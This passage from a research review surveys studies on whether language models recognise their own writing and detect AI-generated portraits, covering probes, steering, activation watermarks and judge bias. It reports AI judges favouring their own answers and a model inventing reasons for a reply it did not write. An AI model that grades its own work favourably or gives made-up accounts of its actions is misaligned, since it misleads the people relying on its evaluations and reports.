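Who wrote the other texts also explains some of the disagreement. Many of the encouraging results come from comparisons with human writing, while *Know Thyself?* used only text from other models. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on both kinds of comparison. When asked about single texts, the models had average accuracies between 39% and 49%, no better than guessing. The researchers then inferred the author from each model's internal activity and altered that activity to steer the model towards the matching answer. This raised the averages to 83%, 66% and 88%. Qwen3-8B's new accuracy was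 99.5% when the other texts were by humans but only 65.7% when they were by Llama.

Zhou and colleagues needed labelled examples to learn which internal patterns went with which author, so these higher scores do not measure what the models can do unaided. Scores after fine-tuning don't either, because fine-tuning can teach a model to claim a style whether or not it is the model's own. St. Amand and colleagues found that training a model on one test of self-recognition usually improved its results on others, which suggests that it learns something general about the style. But they could also train a model to claim a different model's writing, and that carried over to other tests too.

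### Pirates, dragons and edited stories

A model can write in many styles, so it is not obvious which it should recognise as its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) examined this question using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged who had written them, both as its ordinary self and while playing each role.

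As the ordinary assistant, the model did very well on the standard test, giving a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries and nearly zero for human ones. The probability was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate, even though the same weights had produced all of them. The model also gave a high probability that it had written summaries that actually came from its base version.

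As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. G. concludes that the model mainly recognises the assistant character that its later training gave it. This limits what self-recognition can reveal about a text's origin, since a model asked to write in a different voice may later fail to recognise the text as its own.

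Zhu, Bassman and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, had one model write a story and another change part of it, then asked the first model to find the change. Across 36,000 stories and six models, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied greatly between pairs of models. It was lower for longer stories, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

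The earlier calculations showed that more text should help a detector when one author wrote all of it. In this task, a longer story mostly adds places to search. The task also doesn't require self-recognition, because a model can find a passage that differs in style from the rest without knowing which style is its own.

### Models released in 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are far better than their predecessors at naming the company behind a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models at 11 AI companies. They showed five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates.

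| Model asked | Right company (text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI) | Right company (text from the other eight) | Right exact model (all texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Naming a company is easier than naming one of ten models, so these results are not directly comparable with those of *Know Thyself?*. But the easier question probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the 2025 models did no better when asked for the model family. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still behave much like the 2025 models and mostly answer OpenAI or Anthropic.

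The three best models gave similar descriptions of each company's style. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and invented quotations. Fable 5.2 came out after all 34 of the models that wrote the texts, so none of them were its own. It recognised Claude's style the same way it recognised GPT's and Gemini's. In the terms used here, this is attribution, which doesn't require the model to have special access to itself.

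The errors also suggest that the models learned these styles from published examples. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. A new model's training data is unlikely to include much about its own writing, so asking whether that exact model wrote a text may be one of the hardest versions of the question.

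Over-claiming also persists. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts from two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest this may be because a model trained on another model's output can take on its style. Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's output. If Fable 5.2 judged an equal mix of texts from Claude, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, at most about 36% of the texts it attributed to Claude would be Claude's.

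The newest models make few mistakes when telling AI-generated text from human writing. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Tests that compare a model's text only with human writing are therefore no longer of much use for measuring self-recognition.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and a judge that recognised its own work might favour it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly than human annotators did. The annotators chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell roughly in proportion.

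Later work with stricter controls found a smaller effect. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it is bad at judging that kind of question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examined 37,448 comparisons and found that only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded a control baseline. Barkhordar and Thapa found that Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured its own code, but that this preference disappeared once they removed the comments and other surface features.

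A judge can also favour itself without recognising its own text if a label names the author. Panickssery and colleagues labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that such labels shift judgments. In an experiment without labels or differences in style, self-preference was not significant after controls for quality and each judge's severity.

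The best evidence that recognition itself can cause favouritism comes from models that St. Amand and colleagues trained and then used as judges in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model ranks answers to 805 instructions. After learning to recognise its own text, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, though Llama 3.1 8B mostly ranked its own answers lower. They also trained a copy of GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen 3.0 30B's writing as its own, and this copy ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

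## Signs of self-recognition inside the model

When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can inspect the steps the model computes before it answers. Several groups have done this to find out whether models that fail to recognise their own text when asked still carry information about who wrote it.

### Activations, probes and perplexity

When a language model processes a text, it turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The activations vary with the text, while the model's weights stay the same. Each token's list depends only on that token and the ones before it.

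A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights using texts whose authors they already know. If the probe then works on new texts, the activations must contain information about authorship, though the model may not use it.

Perplexity comes from the model's own predictions. For a text of T tokens:

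perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token given the earlier tokens))

If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely options. Low perplexity means the text was easy to predict, so a model's own text should usually score lower than a person's.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared the two methods. Four small models summarised BBC news articles in a sentence or two, and the researchers mixed these with human summaries of the same articles. For each summary, they averaged one layer's activations over all tokens and gave the average to a probe. They did this once with the prompt (the instructions and the article) and once with the summary alone. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

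| Model | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Probe, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.52 |

Without the prompt, perplexity was no better than guessing for the Llama models. For Ministral it was misleading, because the human summaries were easier to predict than the model's own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral's training data may have overlapped with the BBC articles.

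The prompt matters because perplexity reflects both the wording of a text and the predictability of its content. Suppose a summary of a news article mentions a fire in Leeds. A model that has just read the article might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.9, so most of the remaining perplexity comes from the wording, and the model predicts its own wording better than a journalist's. Without the article, "Leeds" might get a probability of 0.001 whoever wrote the summary, and a few such names can outweigh the differences in wording. A teacher who has an essay but not the prompt that may have produced it faces the same problem. A probe works better because its training picks out features that differ consistently between authors, whatever the subject.

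Length and punctuation explain little of the probe's success. When the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Probes trained on one kind of news, such as technology, also worked on other kinds.

But the Llama probes seem to detect machine-written text in general. The probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries was 98.0% accurate on that model's text and 98.7% accurate when Ministral's summaries replaced it. Ministral's probe was more selective, and its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 77–81% on text from the Llama models.

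### A signature added during writing

Ardoin and colleagues also made text easier to trace by changing a model's activations while it wrote, a technique known as steering. At every token, they added a fixed list of random numbers, v, to the activations of one layer:

activations ← activations + 5 × v

The steering vector v has 99.7% of its numbers set to zero, so it changes only about a dozen of the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. This slightly alters the model's choice of words. When an unsteered copy of the model later reads the finished text, its activations shift slightly toward v, and a small neural network can learn to identify from that shift which v was used.

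With two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each steered by its own list, the network attributed 99.1% of texts to the right copy, and 89.3% after another program had heavily paraphrased them. Checking which list the activations resembled more, without a trained network, was right for 84.6% of texts before paraphrasing and 77.8% after. The signature was harder to recover from smaller models.

Signatures became harder to recover as the researchers raised their number from 2 to 20, although the results stayed well above chance. They propose combining several lists, each either present or absent, so that ten lists would allow 1,024 signatures, but they have not tested whether a detector could separate the combined traces. A network trained on Llama's signatures performed close to chance on text written by Ministral.

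This watermark is in the model's activations, whereas others act directly on the choice of tokens, and only someone with the model's weights can read it. A company could use it to check text against its own models in about a fifth of the time it takes to generate the text, but a teacher using a commercial chatbot couldn't, because they don't have the weights. Anyone who learned the secret list could also forge the watermark.

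### Entropy and surprise

The summaries in Ardoin and colleagues' main test came from one model or from people. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared models with each other, using the entropy of their predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If two words each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06 nats. Surprise, −log p, is calculated for the token that actually appears. In the second example, it is 0.01 nats for the likely word and 4.6 for the unlikely one. Entropy is therefore the average surprise expected under the model's predictions, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over an actual text.

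Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This can't be because one model's text was unusually predictable, since all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that text. This is better evidence of self-recognition than the news summaries provide, although 20 simple questions are a narrow test.

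The effect was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. It also depended on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through each stage:

- **Before post-training**, entropy was about the same for the model's own text and for other models' text.
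- **After training on example answers**, entropy was lower for its own text, but only if the text appeared as the assistant's reply.
- **After training on preferences between pairs of answers**, the effect also appeared when the text had another label or none.
- **After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers**, the gap widened further.

The effect appeared before the reinforcement learning stage, so a model does not seem to need training on its own attempts to acquire it.

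G. and Lindsey trace part of it to how a model reacts to surprise. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a fixed text, added one more token, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed as they varied that token. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(change in H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the surprise of the added token. If H is 0.5 nats, S is 1, a is 0.2 and β is zero, the token is twice as surprising as expected, so entropy rises by 20%, to 0.6. The sensitivity, a, was similar in every setting, but β was strongly negative in the chat format and near zero elsewhere. With a β of −0.3, a token exactly as surprising as expected would reduce the entropy from 0.5 to 0.35.

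When a model samples text from its own predictions, the average surprise S equals the entropy H, so S − H averages zero and a negative β can bring the entropy down. Another author's text tends to contain more tokens the model gave low probability, and these push the entropy back up. The researchers also altered the activations that track surprise, and entropy rose or fell as the formula predicts. Altering the activations that track entropy had almost no effect. The researchers still don't know how a representation of surprise changes the next prediction, or what else contributes.

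Low entropy is also not enough for a model to label a text as its own. G. found that Llama 3.1 70B had very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, but assigned almost no probability to having written them.

### A vector for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for the activations behind such claims. They took 290 pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other by the chat version of Llama 3 8B, for which the model had identified both authors correctly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of text and removed the parts linked to simply answering "yes", "A" or "I". The result is a vector, a list of numbers that can be added to the activations just as Ardoin and colleagues' signature can.

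Adding the vector around the middle of the network made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. Without steering, the model guessed that a journalist had written a news report on American election lawsuits. With the vector added, it said it had written the report itself. Removing the vector cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it did not increase "yes" answers to an unrelated question, so the vector doesn't simply make the model more agreeable.

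The researchers also tried adding the vector only to the tokens of a text as the model read it, and not to the model's answer. This "colouring" changed which of two texts the model picked as its own.

The vector's control over the model's claims does not show that it accurately identifies the model's own texts. The texts that most activated the vector were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it most strongly in the opposite direction were unpleasant or technical. The vector seems to measure how much a text resembles a typical assistant's reply. The model's own texts activated it slightly more than other texts did, but its activation correlated only weakly with the model's answers (about 0.11 to 0.14).

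G. ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 70B with a vector based on entropy. Before steering, the model gave an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Strong steering in one direction raised both to about 0.99, and strong steering in the other lowered both to about 0.05. In signal detection terms, steering shifted the model's criterion for identifying a text as its own and destroyed its sensitivity to the difference between its own texts and human ones. Most of the effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's tokens never made the model identify a human text as its own.

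### Replies the model did not write

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models notice when a programmer has inserted a reply in their name. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said the word was an accident.

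Lindsey then repeated the trials while adding a vector for "bread" to the activations at the earlier sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding a vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" vector after the reply. The answer depended partly on what the model's activations had represented before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looked afterwards. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly among the models tested, but Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

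G. and Lindsey found a comparable process in Llama 3.1 70B. For example, they asked it to think of a food, inserted "Haggis is" as the start of its answer, and told it to say afterwards whether someone else had written that opening. In five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone else had. They then replaced the stored activations for the original question with those for a question about the inserted subject, such as haggis, and left the answer unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The same kind of swap could also make the model deny having written an answer that it had written itself, on a topic it had chosen.

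This process did not use the activations that track surprise and entropy. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers swapped only that part of the stored information, but flipped when they swapped everything else. The model's stated verdict and its lower entropy on its own text therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms.

A model has much less evidence about whether it wrote a text when the text appears outside its original conversation. In a running conversation, each time the service sends the transcript, the model can recompute its activations for the question and compare them with the reply. An essay pasted into a new chat arrives without the question, so the model has no earlier plan to compare it with. The label on a message can't replace this evidence. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as a message from the assistant,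 the user or the system. Of 25 open-weight models, 13 internally marked the assistant's messages as their own, even though the model may not have written them.

### Why the answers miss the signal

If a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a person or an AI wrote a text, the model could in principle give the same answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how often this happens in models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from six open-weight families. The models judged German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. The table compares the sensitivity (d′) of the probes with that of the models' own answers, measured from the relative probability of "AI" and "human".

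| | Chat messages | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers before post-training | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers after post-training | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

Several models gave human texts a higher probability of being AI-made than they gave AI texts. A reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain these negative values, because it would lower that probability for all texts alike. In the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages had relatively more verbs.

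Post-training reduced sensitivity by 0.34 on average, though not for every model and kind of text. To find out where in the network this happened, Laubrock took two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, and swapped activations between each model's versions from before and after the first stage of post-training. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping activations at the text's own tokens did not change the answers, but swapping them at the question and answer prompt that followed the text carried over most or all of the change from training. So in the upper half of the network, training had mainly altered how the models used the text to answer the question. In one model's lower layers, it had also changed the representation of the text.

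A probe has a large advantage in this comparison because it learns from correct examples of the same kind of text. In the roughly 939,000 conversations used for the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training, Laubrock found no requests to judge whether a text was AI-made. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to a smaller training set, the resulting model reached a d′ of 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but −0.58 on the chat messages. Features that mark AI-written news can mark human writing in a chat, so a model that learns to use them for one kind of text may reverse its judgments on another.

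A classifier that used only word frequencies matched or beat the probes, so the probes may have detected little more than ordinary differences in vocabulary. Any accurate representation of the text would preserve those differences, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models internally recognized the author.

Laubrock's main experiments concern detection. Post-training may affect self-recognition differently, because the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text better than the base version did. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the chat version's texts had lower perplexity than human ones in 54% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset, but perplexity had almost no relation to its answers. In most comparisons, it would have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity.

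The ten models in *Know Thyself?* named authors with close to chance accuracy, possibly because they too had an internal signal that their answers didn't reflect. The study recorded only their answers, so it can't confirm this. Not every model has this gap between signal and answer. Llama 3.1 70B separated its own summaries from human ones well when G. asked it directly, and the strongest models of late 2026 can usually name the company behind a text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

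Users of commercial models can't attach a probe, but they may recover part of the signal by asking the model to rate its confidence. In a pilot test, Laubrock gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 chat messages written by people and by both models. With every wording of the question, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-made, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.90 for Opus 4.6, depending on the wording.

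## Experiments with portraits of real and generated people

When a chatbot passes image requests to a separate model, the chat model has no drawing style of its own to recognise in a portrait. It may still detect that the portrait is AI-generated, and its training could have taught it what its developer's AI-generated images look like. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026 by mixing photographs of real people with AI-generated faces.

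### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults

Kim and colleagues started with 70 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection of faces. In July 2025, they had ChatGPT's image generator and Google's Imagen 3 each describe every photograph and then make a portrait from the description. This gave 210 pictures, three for each person. Some of the AI portraits may still resemble the person in the original photograph, but the test was only about each picture's origin.

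Each of 19 vision-language models saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 portraits of other people, one at a time. For each portrait, the model answered "REAL" or "AI", rated its confidence and gave a one-sentence reason. The models received no filenames or metadata, and a small white patch covered one corner of every picture to hide any telltale marks there.

The human scores come from an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Volunteers recruited online practiced on four portraits with feedback, then judged 20 more from the same set. Kim and colleagues recalculated the results from the public data, which cover 1,667 adults with an average accuracy of 85.2%. The table compares some of the models with three age groups. Accuracy gives real and AI-made portraits equal weight.

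| Observer | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Adults in their twenties | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | 2.42 | +0.42 |
| Adults in their fifties | 71.8% | 1.24 | about 0 |
| Adults in their sixties | 65.9% | 0.87 | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

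The researchers tested 14 of the models in June 2026, and the best did about as well as adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later they tested five new releases, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Sol's 95% confidence interval, 89.8% to 95.8%, is entirely above the average for adults in their twenties. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol scored 94.3% and did not mistake any real photograph for an AI-generated one.

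Much of the difference between models comes from how readily each one labels a portrait AI. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished real from AI portraits about as well as adults in their fifties, but scored almost 8 points lower because it labeled 68% of the real photographs AI. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias and labeled 82% of the AI portraits real. People of all ages showed little bias, and older people scored lower because they were less able to tell the portraits apart.

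If Fable 5's judgments followed the bell curves described earlier, a threshold that favored neither answer would raise its accuracy from 88.6% to about 96%. A user can't adjust that threshold directly, but counting only Fable 5's high-confidence "AI" answers might help. Its average confidence was 9.3 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

A model's price and general reputation were poor predictors of its score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.7 points higher than Opus 4.8, a more expensive model from the same company. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had a strong reputation for coding, came twelfth.

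### Answers that change between runs

To find out how much the four labelled examples mattered, Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different examples. Over the original pass and the five new ones, the average model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the portraits. Fable 5 was the steadiest, at 11.4%, and GPT-5.6 Terra the least steady, at 36.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over the five new passes but fell to 84.5% on one of them.

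Some of these changes had nothing to do with the examples. When the researchers reran an identical prompt about two weeks later, Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers and GPT-5.5 changed 9.1%. Changing the examples raised these figures to 6.8% and 11.4%. The examples therefore explain most of Sonnet 4.6's instability but little of GPT-5.5's. The source of the variation doesn't matter to someone who asks about a picture only once, because either kind can reverse the answer.

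The reasons the models gave help little in deciding which answers to trust. The most common one, that the face looked too smooth, appeared in 49.4% of the explanations. Answers that mentioned smoothness were right 24.4 percentage points more often than average on AI portraits but 77.6 points less often on real photographs, because the models mostly mentioned it when they had answered "AI", whether or not that was correct. The cue does carry some information, since "AI" answers that mentioned it were right 12.2 points more often than those that did not.

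### A thousand portraits with 50 fakes

AI-made portraits may be much rarer than real ones among the pictures that a website or employer wants to check. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 portraits are AI-made and that each observer makes errors at the same rates as in the test.

Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also labeled 15 of the 66 real photographs (22.7%) as AI. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 80.3% of the ChatGPT portraits and 93.9% of the Imagen ones, an average of 87.1%, and labeled one real photograph (1.5%) as AI. At these rates, in a set of 50 AI portraits and 950 real photographs, Fable 5 would flag all 50 AI portraits and about 216 real photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about 44 AI portraits and 14 real photographs.

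| Observer | AI portraits flagged (of 50) | Real photographs flagged (of 950) | Share of flagged portraits that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 216 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 14 | 75% |
| Average adult | 42 | 136 | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 14 | 39% |

Llama 4 Maverick, the least accurate model in the study, would be right about a larger share of the portraits it flagged than Fable 5 would, but it would miss 41 of the 50 fakes. Which model is more useful depends on what happens to a flagged picture. Fable 5 could narrow 1,000 portraits down to 266 for someone to examine, with little risk of missing a fake. Sol's flags are much better evidence, but if a dating site banned everyone whose picture Sol flagged, about a quarter of them would have used a real photograph.

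Both models' false-alarm rates are uncertain. Sol's depends on a single photograph, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 8%, or 3 to 77 false alarms among the 950 real photographs. Fable 5's rate comes from the worst of its six passes. Its accuracy over the other five averaged 91.9%, so it can have labelled at most about 16% of real photographs as AI. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 154 photographs, and a quarter of its flags would be correct.

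### How good are people at this?

People scored much lower in other studies than the 85% average in Kim and Kim's experiment. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised 62% of real photographs as real but only 20% of ChatGPT-made faces as synthetic. These rates correspond to a d′ of about −0.5, meaning that participants judged the generated faces to be real more often than the photographs.

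*What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises several earlier experiments. In the largest, 50,444 participants correctly classified 76% of synthetic pictures and 74% of authentic ones. The pictures included groups and full figures as well as portraits. In an international study of 3,002 people, accuracy on images was slightly below 50%. In another experiment, accuracy on faces was 48.2% without training and 59% after participants had seen examples of typical flaws.

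Kim and colleagues suggest that their participants did well because the portraits were clean and similar in style, and perhaps because people have learned to spot AI pictures as these pictures have become more common. The practice round may also have helped, since it showed participants the right answers for both generators.

The participants were also not a representative sample. Nearly half were in their twenties, and only 79 were in their sixties. Most used phones. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers, so the small screen may explain some of the older participants' difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed people on these portraits, but its lead could be larger or smaller on another set.

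### Pictures from a model's own maker

Kim and colleagues' results don't suggest that models are better at detecting pictures from their own company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71.2% of the portraits made by ChatGPT, also an OpenAI product, and 86.4% of those made by Google's Imagen 3. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also caught fewer of the ChatGPT portraits. These portraits were probably more convincing, since xAI's Grok 4.3 showed an even wider gap and people also found them harder to detect.

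*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) compared models and makers more systematically. The study used 50 FFHQ photographs and 50 portraits from each of seven image generators, all available by December 2025. Six vision-language models from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance judged the pictures one at a time. The table shows their accuracy on the portraits from OpenAI's and Google's generators, with results in bold where the model and the generator have the same maker.

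| Detector | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **84.3%** | **72.1%** | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | **51.4%** | **50.7%** | 91.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | **60.7%** | **37.9%** | 76.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 74.3% | 72.1% | **67.1%** | **67.8%** |
| Gemini 2.5 | 80.0% | 44.3% | **79.9%** | **40.3%** |
| Seed 1.6 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 76.5% | 47.7% |

The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the ten pairings of a model with its own maker's generator and the other 32 pairings (p = 0.384). The own-maker pairings averaged 61.2% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the others. The difficulty of detecting OpenAI's and Google's newest generators explains only part of this gap. After adjusting for each detector's overall accuracy and each generator's difficulty, accuracy for the own-maker pairings was still 2 to 3 points lower than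 expected.

Ten pairings are too few to rule out a small advantage. They also cover only OpenAI and Google. ByteDance makes both Seed 1.6 and the Seedream generators, and Seed scored just 47.1% and 57.1% on Seedream images, so including these pairings would lower the own-maker average further.

Portraits from Gemini 3 were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Gemini 3 scored highest on them, at 67.8%, but this was only two points above GPT-5.2. It scored between 64% and 74% on every generator, so its score on its own portraits was not unusual for it.

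Salamon and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for each pairing and no separate false-alarm rate, so their results can't show whether a high-scoring model was better at distinguishing generated portraits from real ones or just more likely to answer "AI".

In a second experiment, the models saw a real photograph beside an AI portrait and had to pick the fake. They were again slightly less accurate when the portrait came from a model by their own maker, averaging 60.6% compared with 63.9% for other portraits. Gemini 2.5 identified Gemini 3's portraits as fake only 21.3% of the time, so it usually mistook them for real photographs.

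These experiments measure detection of generated portraits rather than self-recognition. A model could recognise its maker's style and still do no better on its maker's portraits, if it recognised other generators' styles equally well. But the results count against the idea that a chatbot is especially good at judging whether a portrait came from its own image tool.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) found a similar pattern with photographs of objects. It used 200 pictures of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as damaged parcels and spoiled food, and 1,200 AI versions of them. Gemini 3 Pro flagged only 7% of the pictures from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image as AI-generated, but 98.5% of those from Tencent's generator. GPT-5.1 flagged 5% of the pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL flagged 95% of the pictures from Alibaba's generator,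 but GPT-5.1 also flagged 95% of them, and people flagged 93%.

None of the four models that Tan and colleagues tested called any of the 200 real photographs AI-generated. They were much more reluctant to give that answer than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. The study used different pictures and different models, and its instructions allowed the answer "unsure", so it can't show which of these made the models so cautious. A model that rarely calls real photographs of parcels AI-generated may do so more often with photographs of faces.

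Generators leave recognisable traces despite the lack of an own-maker advantage. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers on pictures from four newer generators, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, using one picture per generator for each of 157 subjects. When tested on 40 other subjects, the classifiers could attribute pictures to the right generator from texture. As with text, a picture can contain evidence of its source that a chat model does not use.

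### Gemini and Google's watermark

A company's model might also recognise the company's generated pictures by their watermarks. Google adds SynthID, an invisible signal in the pixels, to pictures from Gemini, and pictures from Gemini's website also carry a visible logo. Salamon and colleagues tested whether these marks helped Gemini detect Google's generated portraits. They prepared five groups of 50 portraits and re-processed some of them to disrupt the invisible watermark.

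| Portraits | Invisible watermark | Visible logo | Gemini answered "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the developer interface | Yes | No | 94% |
| From the website | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| From the website, logo cropped out | Yes | No | 90% |
| Website portraits, re-processed | Disrupted | Yes | 100% |
| Website portraits, re-processed and cropped | Disrupted | No | 100% |

Gemini did no better on portraits with an intact watermark. With the logo cropped out, it detected 90% of the watermarked portraits and 100% of the re-processed ones. Salamon and colleagues suggest that adding the watermark may hide some of the small flaws that would otherwise help Gemini recognise an AI picture.

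A simpler explanation is that re-processing the portraits may have left new traces that made them easier to detect. The researchers say that it probably amplified existing flaws. Their experiment can't separate the effect of re-processing from the effect of damaging the watermark, because every portrait without an intact watermark had been re-processed. Separating them would require pictures that Google's generator made without a watermark, or watermarked pictures that went through a similar step and still had a readable watermark afterwards.

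The gap between 90% and 100% is also small, amounting to five of the 50 portraits. If five answers change, all in the same direction, a standard two-sided test gives p = 0.06. The paper reports p = 0.002, apparently because its test used Gemini's graded scores instead of its yes-or-no answers.

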